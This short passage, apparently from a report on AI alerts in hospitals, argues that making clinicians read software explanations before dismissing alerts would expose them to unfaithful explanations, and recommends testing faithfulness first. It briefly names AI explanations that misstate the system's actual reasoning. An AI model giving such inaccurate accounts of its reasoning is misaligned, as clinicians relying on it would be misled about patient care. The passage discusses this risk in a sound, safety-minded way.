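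The remedies can also work against each other. A hospital that found its clinicians were not reading the explanations could make the software display them before anyone could dismiss an alert. More clinicians would then read them, but any unfaithful explanations, harmless while unread, would become harmful. This is a good reason to test whether explanations are faithful before making anyone read them.
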